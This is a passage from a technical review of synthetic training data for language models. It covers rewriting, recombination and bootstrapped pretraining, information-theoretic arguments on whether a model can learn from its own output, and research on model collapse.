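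Kotha and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite a small collection of documents and then trained it on its own rewrites, so the model writing the text was no stronger than the model learning from it. Its accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, rose by 16.6 points. The same amount of training on the original documents added at most 3.5 points. The rewrites contained no outside facts, so they must have helped the model learn what the documents already said.

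The method worked less well when the questions were less closely related to the text. On anatomy questions paired with the textbook *Gray's Anatomy*, training on rewritten text added at most 3.0 points, and training on the original text added 1.5. Letting the model look up passages while it answered added 12.6 points, so the book contained useful information that the model had not learned in training.

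A better generator again made little difference. On QuALITY, replacing a 3-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion one raised an 8-billion student's score by 3.8 points, and going to 70 billion added only 1.2 more. Training the generator on the documents first did not help either. A data loop built on simple rewriting would therefore gain mostly in its first round, because a better student would not write much better text for its successor.

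One possible remedy is to train the generator to write what the student has not yet learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one such system, SynPro. It trains a student until the student's loss stops improving, then adjusts the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to that student. The adjusted generator rewrites the same documents, and the cycle repeats. Each round of rewriting depends on the student's current weaknesses, so later rounds can still teach it something new.

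### Building new questions from documents

Simple rewriting also runs out of useful variations. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthLLM, a Microsoft system meant to avoid this by recombining ideas from different documents. SynthLLM uses about 520,000 mathematical web documents to build a graph that links topics and concepts found in the same document. A random walk through the graph picks a set of related concepts, and a search finds two documents that match them. A large Mistral model then writes a question based on both documents, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the answer.

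The team compared these questions with reworded versions of existing ones, starting from the same 2,000 documents. Rewording stopped helping as the dataset grew, but recombined questions still raised scores when the team generated 150 per document.

The full dataset had 7.4 million examples, or about 4.5 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it scored 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 48.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. A stronger model wrote the answers, so this is distillation, and the result shows only that a weaker model can catch up with a stronger one.

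To predict the effect of more data, the team fitted

error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E,

where D is the number of synthetic tokens and D_l stands for what the model had already learned. The curve correctly predicted the scores at 4.5 billion tokens from smaller runs. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM*, a summary for a general audience, lists as a finding that performance levels off at 300 billion tokens. That is an extrapolation to 67 times more data than anyone had tested. At 1 trillion tokens, the same curves put the 3-billion-parameter model at 83.1% and the 8-billion one at 82.6%. A smaller model is unlikely to overtake a larger one from the same family on identical data, so the plateau may well lie somewhere else.

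### Rewrite or repeat?

*Kimi K2* compares rewriting with repetition. Moonshot's researchers trained an early version of the model on encyclopaedic text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. About 70% of the total gain came from the single rewrite, which suggests that clearer or more useful wording mattered more than variety. The report does not identify the rewriting model, so distillation may have contributed.

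Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining generates new training text without a stronger model. Yang and colleagues first pretrain a model on a fixed corpus. Then they find pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and train the model to write one document of a pair from the other. The resulting synthesiser writes new documents based on those in the corpus. Finally, they train a new model from scratch on both the corpus and the new documents.

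Ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent, so it makes little use of the links between them. If two documents d₁ and d₂ share an underlying concept c, the probability of the second given the first is

p(d₂|d₁) = ∫ p(d₂|c) p(c|d₁) dc.

To predict d₂, the synthesiser has to infer the concept from d₁ and then express it in a new way. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the output is varied because the source documents are varied and many different documents can follow from each one.

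The team tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, every model trained on 200 billion tokens, and the corpus had 10 billion. In the larger one, every model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the corpus had 50 billion. A reference model had access to 10 to 20 times as much real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Experiment and measure | Repetition only | Repetition and synthetic text | More real text |
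|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, question answering | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Smaller, perplexity on web text | 5.74 | 5.21 | 4.72 |
| Larger, question answering | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Larger, perplexity on web text | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.39 |

On question answering, synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of the extra real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. But in the larger experiment, it gave only a sixth of the improvement in perplexity that the extra real text gave. Synthetic text beat the extra real text on two of the six question sets in that experiment, which suggests that differences this small are partly noise.

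The larger experiment also produced a better synthesiser. Factual errors appeared in 8.7% of its documents, down from 15.1% in the smaller experiment, compared with 1.8% for real text. The share of documents unrelated to their source fell from 25.6% to 7.8%. The larger experiment did not achieve a much larger share of the possible benefit, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of more accurate output.

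Yang and colleagues matched the number of training tokens but not the total compute, which for their method also includes the first pretraining run, training the synthesiser and generating up to 125 billion tokens. If the first run was as long as the final one, the method more than doubles the compute. They also used the same training settings for every model, and strong weight decay might have improved the repetition baseline.

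In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, as in their earlier work on weight decay and ensembles. Their properly tuned baseline, the best recipe for repeating the text, reached a loss of 3.55. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote every document up to 32 times as a Wikipedia article. Mixing in the rewrites lowered the loss to 3.41, as if the student had 1.48 times as much real text, but further rewrites looked unlikely to help much.

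Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the saving in data to 1.64-fold. Splitting the original into pieces instead of rewriting it, and having Llama write a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next, raised the saving to 1.80-fold. All three methods also improved the best loss that an ensemble could reach, which training on text from an earlier copy of the student did not.

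The generator was much stronger than the student, so distillation may account for some of the gain. Kim and colleagues argue against this because a student five times larger gained even more from the same generator. Kang's fitted curves instead show synthetic text becoming less useful as models grow. But Kang's models had plenty of fresh web text, while Kim's larger student had only 200 million tokens to repeat and was more likely to memorise them.

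Rewriting reduced the need for fresh data, but it took many synthetic tokens. Thirty-two rewrites of each document came to about 3.7 billion tokens and had the same effect as about 96 million fresh ones. Replacing each fresh token therefore took nearly 40 synthetic tokens, or about 14 with the inserted explanations.

Counting operations also understates the computing time needed to generate text. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is about 9,200 tokens a second per chip, or roughly 3% of the chip's peak speed, while large training runs commonly reach 30% or more. Larger generators take much longer. The 70-billion-parameter model used for REWIRE, another dataset, needed about 352,000 chip-hours to generate 400 billion tokens.

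Repetition is therefore the better choice at first. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports experiments with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, in which tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. With eight passes, the value of a repeated token fell to about 65% in runs with 300 tokens per parameter, and to zero or less in runs with five tokens per parameter. In the formula from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, by contrast, repeats lose value faster when there is more text per parameter. The point at which rewriting becomes worthwhile in a very large run is therefore uncertain.

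Once a model has trained on the same text a few times, the evidence favours adding rewrites while continuing to repeat the originals. The two best-controlled recipes, from Yang's and Kim's teams, both do this. Developers can also rewrite text that their filters would otherwise discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with tutorials based on low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Tutorials based on high-quality pages raised it to 14.3, but such pages are scarce. Moonshot tested ten rewrites but was cautious with its own model, using no more than two for any large corpus.

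## Whether a model's own output can contain new information

Rewriting and repetition let models learn more from text that people have written. Once that text runs short, models would have to learn something from their own output for a data loop to continue. According to a well-known argument from information theory, they cannot.

### The impossibility argument

The entropy H of an unknown quantity is the average number of bits it takes to record its value. A number chosen at random from eight possibilities has an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information between the world, W, and some data, D, is the amount by which seeing the data reduces the entropy of the world:

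I(W;D) = H(W) − H(W|D).

Suppose W is a random three-digit binary number and D contains its first two digits. One digit remains unknown, so I(W;D) is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with whatever produced it. Suppose a program receives only the first two digits of a random binary number W. It can restate them in many ways, but its output cannot carry more than 2 bits of information about W. If the program also guesses the third digit at random, its output contains something that was not in the data, but the guess is as likely to be wrong as right, so it carries no information about W.

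For a data loop, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world, W, generates the data, D.
2. Training turns D into a model, M, with no other input that depends on W.
3. M writes synthetic data, S.
4. A new model, M′, trains on S alone.
5. By the inequality, I(W;M′) ≤ I(W;S) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).
6. A model improves only by gaining information about W.
7. M′ therefore cannot be better than M, and further rounds cannot help.

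*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) points out that the inequality applies to every self-training algorithm that fits this description. Any fault must therefore lie in the description of the loop or the idea of improvement.

The description does not fit the best recipes for rewriting, because they keep going back to D. If M rereads D while it writes, or if M′ trains on D as well as S, then M′ can contain at most I(W;D) of information about W, instead of I(W;M). I(W;D) is usually larger, because a model usually absorbs only part of its training text. This is how Llama could learn so much from its own rewrites in Kotha and colleagues' experiment.

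### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to extract the information, which weakens the idea that a model improves only by gaining information about W. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans before and after decryption, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An eavesdropper with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the message.

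To capture the difference, they define information relative to a family F of predictors that a particular learner is able to use. H_F(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in F can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_F(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X).

If F contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. If F is smaller, processing X can increase it.

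For example, let X be two random binary digits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a predictor that can only add up weighted inputs does no better than chance, so the usable information for that predictor is zero. If a program multiplies the two digits and supplies the product as a third input, the same kind of predictor can get Y right every time. This raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, although the program's only input was X.

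### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system that learned a great deal from its own output. It reached superhuman strength at chess without training on any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses both to look many moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games, so the next search starts from a stronger network.

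The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a player with unlimited computing power could work it out from the rules alone. In terms of mutual information, the millions of games that AlphaZero played against itself therefore added nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the games also added almost no information under algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, because a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the trained network. Yet the network's knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy takes up megabytes, and nobody can get it from the rules without a vast amount of computation.

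Language models can also store the results of computation in this way. Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model without outside feedback cannot create information it does not already have. But models are often better at judging answers than at writing them, so a model can pick out its best answers and train on those. This process, which Huang and Block call sharpening, makes the model more likely to produce a good answer on its first attempt, when previously it would have had to generate many answers and compare them.

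If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers would be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on the majority answers could come close to that accuracy in a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same procedure makes it almost always wrong. Sharpening also stops helping once the model's first attempt is as good as the best answer it can recognise.

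### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues argue that usable information has two shortcomings as a measure of training data. It limits the computation needed to run a predictor but not the computation needed to find one, and it measures only how predictable something is, not how much a model has to learn to predict it. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

The definition starts from the problem of recording a dataset x in as few bits as possible. One way is to write down a program P that predicts the data, then use its predictions to encode the data compactly. The best program within a given limit on computing time, P*, minimises the expected total

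|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(x)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which represents the structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated pattern has little of either.

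In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the estimate. This area is small if the loss never falls, because there is nothing to learn, or if it falls at once, because there is little to learn. Their more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times smaller but ranks datasets in a similar order.

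One test of this idea used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A language model received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training result | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
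| 15 | Periodic | Loss falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Loss does not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex moving patterns | Loss keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs that generated the data are almost identical and use the same amount of computation. Computation can therefore produce trivial or useless data just as easily as data worth learning from.

Rearranging existing data can also change what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final position, which the model could work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format was harder and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the first, and were clearly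 better at judging which side was ahead.

The value of a dataset also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little compute learned a growing collection of facts about how the patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, models that could work through the intermediate steps did better by applying the rule one step at a time. This needs only a short program, so the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, but if a data loop relied on this kind of synthetic exercise, a stronger successor might have less to learn from it.

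*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity as a training signal, rewarding a generator according to how much each new batch of its text lowers a learner's loss on the text generated so far. But epiplexity counts all structure alike, so a generator could get high rewards for text about an invented game with intricate rules, from which the learner would learn a great deal about the game and perhaps nothing else useful.

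### Open and closed loops

The impossibility argument also assumes that nothing from outside enters the loop. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this the dividing line between synthetic data that helps and synthetic data that does not. They call a loop closed if everything after the first model comes from that model and random numbers. It is open if some outside signal X, such as a test result or a measurement, influences which outputs the next model learns from and carries information about the world that D lacks. In each round,

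I(W;M′) ≤ I(W;M) + I(W;X|M).

The last term is the information the signal adds to what is already in the model. Random sampling produces varied candidates, and the signal identifies the good ones.

This term is limited because a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit, so a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average.

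Li and colleagues saw a closed loop fail when they trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, then trained it repeatedly on its own judgements. The model had to infer the requirements from the conversation because it wasn't given a correct list. It accepted fewer responses in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable when read alone.

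A loop can be open even if one model plays every role, as long as some roles have information that others lack. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger reads a document and sets a task based on it, and a judge uses the same document to write the marking criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. This works only if the criteria depend on something in the document that the task does not reveal. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on programming tasks that self-play soon levels off unless each round gives the solver more to learn. Its three remedies are to bring in outside material, to use larger models or longer thinking time, and to let weak and strong roles train each other in turn.

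Li and colleagues' criterion does not explain AlphaZero, whose training loop had no outside signal except the rules of the game. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so by the formula they could add perhaps a hundred thousand bits, far less than the network learned. A proof checker's rules are also short, and they determine its verdicts, so a model that already knows the rules gains no mutual information from a verdict, but it does gain the result of a calculation that it could not reliably do itself. A laboratory measurement is different because no calculation from D would have produced it.

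The criterion also leaves the role of a frozen judge unclear. Li and colleagues count fixed judges among the useful outside signals because they cannot drift with the model. But a judge trained only on D adds no information beyond D. It can still stop later models from forgetting, or pass on something from D that the current model missed.

The inequality also doesn't predict that a closed loop will get worse, because it allows mutual information to stay constant forever. Li and colleagues present collapse as the expected outcome, but the decline in model collapse comes from sampling and training errors.

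### Language models as lossy compressors

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue more broadly against self-improvement. In their view, a language model is an approximate summary of the statistics of its training text. They contrast it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. This method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight.

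Their central argument does not need the data-processing inequality. Suppose that a model with distribution Q writes text and a successor with distribution R trains on it. The successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖R),

where the second term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. With a finite sample, the successor will differ from its predecessor, but nothing in the objective makes the difference an improvement.

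They illustrate the point with 48 hidden rules from a library of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of binary digits. A program sees the first eight digits, picks a rule that fits them, and then receives one more digit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the extra digit comes from the rule the program has picked. In the other two loops, it comes from the hidden rule. One uses a random position in the sequence, and the other uses the position where the leading candidate rules disagree most.

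| Source of extra digits | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rule found | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True digit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True digit, most disputed position | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

If the program never found a rule, the averages count it as taking 15 rounds. In all three loops, the chosen rule always agreed with every digit the program had accepted, so checking for internal consistency would not have shown which loops were working.

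The experiment is a good illustration but weak evidence about AI, because its design guarantees the result. A digit generated by the current rule can never contradict that rule. Identifying one rule among 11,250 also takes at least 13.5 bits, and the program starts with only eight. The closed loop fails because it lacks information, as the inequality requires. The experiment does not test AlphaZero's situation, where the information is sufficient but the computation is hard.

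In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues fixed the evidence at 16 digits and let a search consider longer and longer rules. The predictions improved without any new data, and the best method reached 74.8% accuracy. A small Transformer trained on the same 16 digits reached 54.4%. The search had an advantage because its library contained the right answer, while the Transformer started from nothing. But the improvement from a larger search supports the researchers' view that computation can expose what the evidence already implies. They regard the data-processing inequality as an upper limit that gives little indication of which method will come closest to it.

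They also tested 26 existing language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences that use only three different digits. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that blends many methods and gives this code a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, behind it. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model fell 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

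The 3.3-bit standard depends on the arbitrary choice of a 10% weight. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled about 7 to 13 bits behind, which would be consistent with a smaller weight. The test also leaves out any probability a model gives to something other than the three digits, and for one model this was as much as 83%. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge both points and limit their conclusion to models read in this unusual way. In any case, a model can fall short of ideal induction and still improve, as AlphaZero did.

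The main objection is that the argument applies to models that only imitate their own text, and leading developers do much more than that. Zenil and colleagues hold that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models such as programs or equations and testing them. They define this by what a system does, so a neural network that writes programs, runs them and keeps the ones that work would qualify. They accept that a system can improve by checking its work with a proof checker, a speed test or the rules of a game, and they describe two leading commercial systems, Fable and Astra, as already more than purely statistical models.

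The share of outside data can also become very small. In the simplest case, each new generation is a mixture of the true distribution and the previous model. If the true distribution's share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error never disappears. These figures assume perfect training on unlimited samples, but they show that the total amount of correction matters more than the share in any one round.

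### What the inequality rules out

A closed loop cannot discover facts that its data does not determine. AlphaZero could play chess forever without learning who won the 1972 world championship. Similarly, a language model cannot work out the result of a drug trial that nobody has run unless existing data implies it. Some of its guesses will be right, but only observation or experiment can show which ones. Much of the knowledge that Tom Reed thinks an automated researcher would lack is of this kind.

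The inequality does not stop a model from working out consequences of what it already has. It can prove a theorem from known axioms, find a bug in a program, connect two papers that nobody has read together, or learn to do quickly what it first did through slow calculation. For a learner with limited computing power, these results can be as useful as new facts. Their value depends on the subject. In mathematics and games, a few rules determine an enormous number of answers that nobody has yet worked out. In medicine or history, a model soon reaches questions that only new observations can settle.

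Research on training data is partly like chess, in that a system can answer some questions by computation alone. The corpus, the training code, the random seed and the test together determine which of two data filters produces the higher-scoring model, so a system can find out by training a model with each filter, without any new facts about the world. This takes a great deal of compute and shows only which model does better on that test. The system still has to learn from people whether a higher score makes the model more useful to them.

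## Model collapse

A model trained on its predecessor's output usually loses some of what the predecessor had learned. Over many generations, these losses can add up to model collapse.

### Four meanings of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Most of these definitions describe one of four kinds of damage.

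| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rising error | The average loss on real data goes up. Some papers count any increase, others only a severe or unlimited one. |
| Vanishing rare cases | The model stops producing unusual words, facts or styles. |
| Loss of diversity | The model's output narrows towards a few typical examples. |
| Worse scaling | Extra training data lowers the loss by less than it should, or not at all. |

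One kind of damage can occur without the others, and an average can obscure it. If rare material makes up 1% of the text and the loss on it rises by 0.5, the average loss rises by 0.005. Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

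### The simplest case

Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A program draws 100 samples and fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It then draws 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, fits another normal distribution to those, and repeats.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with n samples the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. For n = 100, the expected variance after k rounds is therefore

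E[σ_k²] = 0.99^k,

which is 0.90 after 10 rounds and 0.37 after 100. The mean drifts too, because each fit misses the previous mean by a random amount and nothing pulls it back. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from where it started.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. The expected value stays at 1 only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in the rest. Such runs also raise the average under maximum likelihood, where the variance after 100 rounds averages about 0.37 but is only about 0.13 in the median run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single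 runs, since nobody can afford to train a long series of language models many times and average the results.

Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.37. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below 0.98.

Rare items disappear much sooner. A word that occurs once in a corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from a resampled corpus of the same size, and if it is absent, it can never return. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a symbol with λ occurrences in the first dataset survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over 100 rounds, the guaranteed chance of survival is 63% for a word that occurred 100 times, but only 1% for a word that occurred once.

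Finite samples are the only source of error in the resampled corpus, but Shumailov and colleagues name two others. The first is a model too limited to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts its own peak somewhere between them, however many samples it receives. The second is imperfect training, which fails to find the best available model even with unlimited data. The method used to generate text can add to the damage. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common methods favour likely words, so even a perfect model's output would contain too few unlikely ones.

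### Replacing the real data

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with an experiment on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set. They trained the next generation only on these continuations and repeated the process.

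Later generations of the model produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity (a measure of average prediction error) rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When the training data for each generation included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

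Several choices made the test severe. The model was small, and it generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety. Most importantly, the main test stopped training on the original articles after the first round. The theory makes the same assumption. Its general formula lets each dataset mix new output with the previous dataset and the original data, but the proofs use only new output, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Author Correction*.

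### Keeping the real data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if each round adds synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it. The paper analyses a linear model with d weights, which predicts a label y from inputs x. The true rule is y = x·w plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from T real examples. Each model then labels the same T inputs, with fresh noise, to train the next model.

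The table shows later models' errors as multiples of the first model's expected error, σ²d/(T − d − 1). In the middle column, all the data come from the latest model, but the dataset grows by T examples each round.

| Round | Data replaced | Synthetic only, growing | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

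When each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error. When the data accumulate instead, those from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

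*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this bound to other statistical models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists many further proofs that mixing in real data reduces collapse. One of these is in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how much synthetic data can safely be added to a language model's training set and shows that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone.

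Accumulating data prevents a breakdown by keeping the error bounded, but it gives no reason to expect progress. In the linear model, the error is always lowest for the first member of the sequence, which learned from real data only.

Gerstgrasser's team also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting from scratch with a new model each round. The loss rose when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. Accumulation gave later models more text to train on, so to test whether the extra text explained the result, the team also tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly than when the data was replaced. The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data doesn't have to be written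 by humans, only better than what the models in the loop can write.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared, although it still produced both men and women. Rare features can be lost even when the original data is kept.

### Whether a small synthetic share spoils scaling

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar linear model. They fix the share of synthetic data and let the total amount grow. When the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of weights, d, the error is approximately

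error = σ²d/n + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. More data shrinks only the first term. The second is a floor, and Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that a synthetic share of just 1% can stop larger datasets from helping.

The floor is very low when the synthetic share is small: c²/10,000 at 1%, compared with c²/4 at 50%. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share contributes as much error as the ordinary term only when there are 10,000 examples per weight. Adding synthetic data can also reduce the total error despite the floor. With σ² still at 1 and 10 real examples per weight, the error is about 0.1. Adding an equal number of synthetic examples changes it to about 0.05 + c²/4, which is lower if c² is below 0.2.

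The theorem also covers more than model-generated data, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Human-written text on another subject would count. The theorem applies to a data loop to the extent that the generator's errors do not shrink as its own training data grow. In Gerstgrasser's linear model, those errors come only from finite samples, so they shrink with more data. Errors from a model's limited capacity or from a biased way of generating text would not shrink.

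The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob's team trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories, some written by a large model and some by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the fall in loss, but the team only expected a plateau and did not observe one. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rephrased text in their larger, single-round experiments, but their results with textbook-style text resembled collapse.

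A better learning method might remove the floor. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the data, can fail to find the right answer when some of the data are synthetic, but that other algorithms can find it with any amount of synthetic data. In a related problem, they weight data differently by generation, which requires knowing which generation produced each example.

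### Which assumptions match practice

Schaeffer and colleagues weigh these results by how closely each set-up resembles pretraining at leading developers. They list five realistic conditions: compute grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic text accumulates beside real text, and the real share falls. Replacing earlier data violates the fourth condition and is unrealistic, because existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. They therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They expect models to lose some rare material, but say the amount is unknown, and they leave open whether scaling will change.

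One of their arguments is that if a corpus of D items starts with N equally common values, the number of rounds until only one value remains is proportional to D log N. For corpora of trillions of tokens, this would mean trillions of rounds. But the calculation covers only total collapse. In the same model, more than a third of the words that occur once vanish in the first round, however large the corpus is.

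Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed a test to follow several of these conditions. At each stage, a small Llama or Gemma model regenerates all the earlier training text, and the team adds a fixed amount of new human text. The human share falls from all of the text to about a sixth of it over six stages. The team could not reliably observe collapse with fewer stages. The test is still harsher than true accumulation, because the regenerated text replaces the earlier human text.

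The team's remedy is to exclude from the training loss any token to which the model already assigns a very high probability, such as 90%. Models tend to be most confident about their own writing, so this reduces its influence. With this change, the models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

### Self-training in larger language models

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) tested self-training on OLMo-2, a family of capable open models. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It wrote each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real passage. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original pretraining corpus after the third round.

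| Prompt | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| None | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3 tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64 tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Training on the synthetic text lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.2 points. A billion tokens of real text, used in the same way, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by at least 0.7 points and left the larger model's almost unchanged, so the training settings were not the main problem. Nakamura's team also tried keeping only the third of the synthetic text with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, in a single round on the smaller model. The middle third left the average score at 59.9, and the other two lowered it slightly. No method of writing or filtering the text raised the average.

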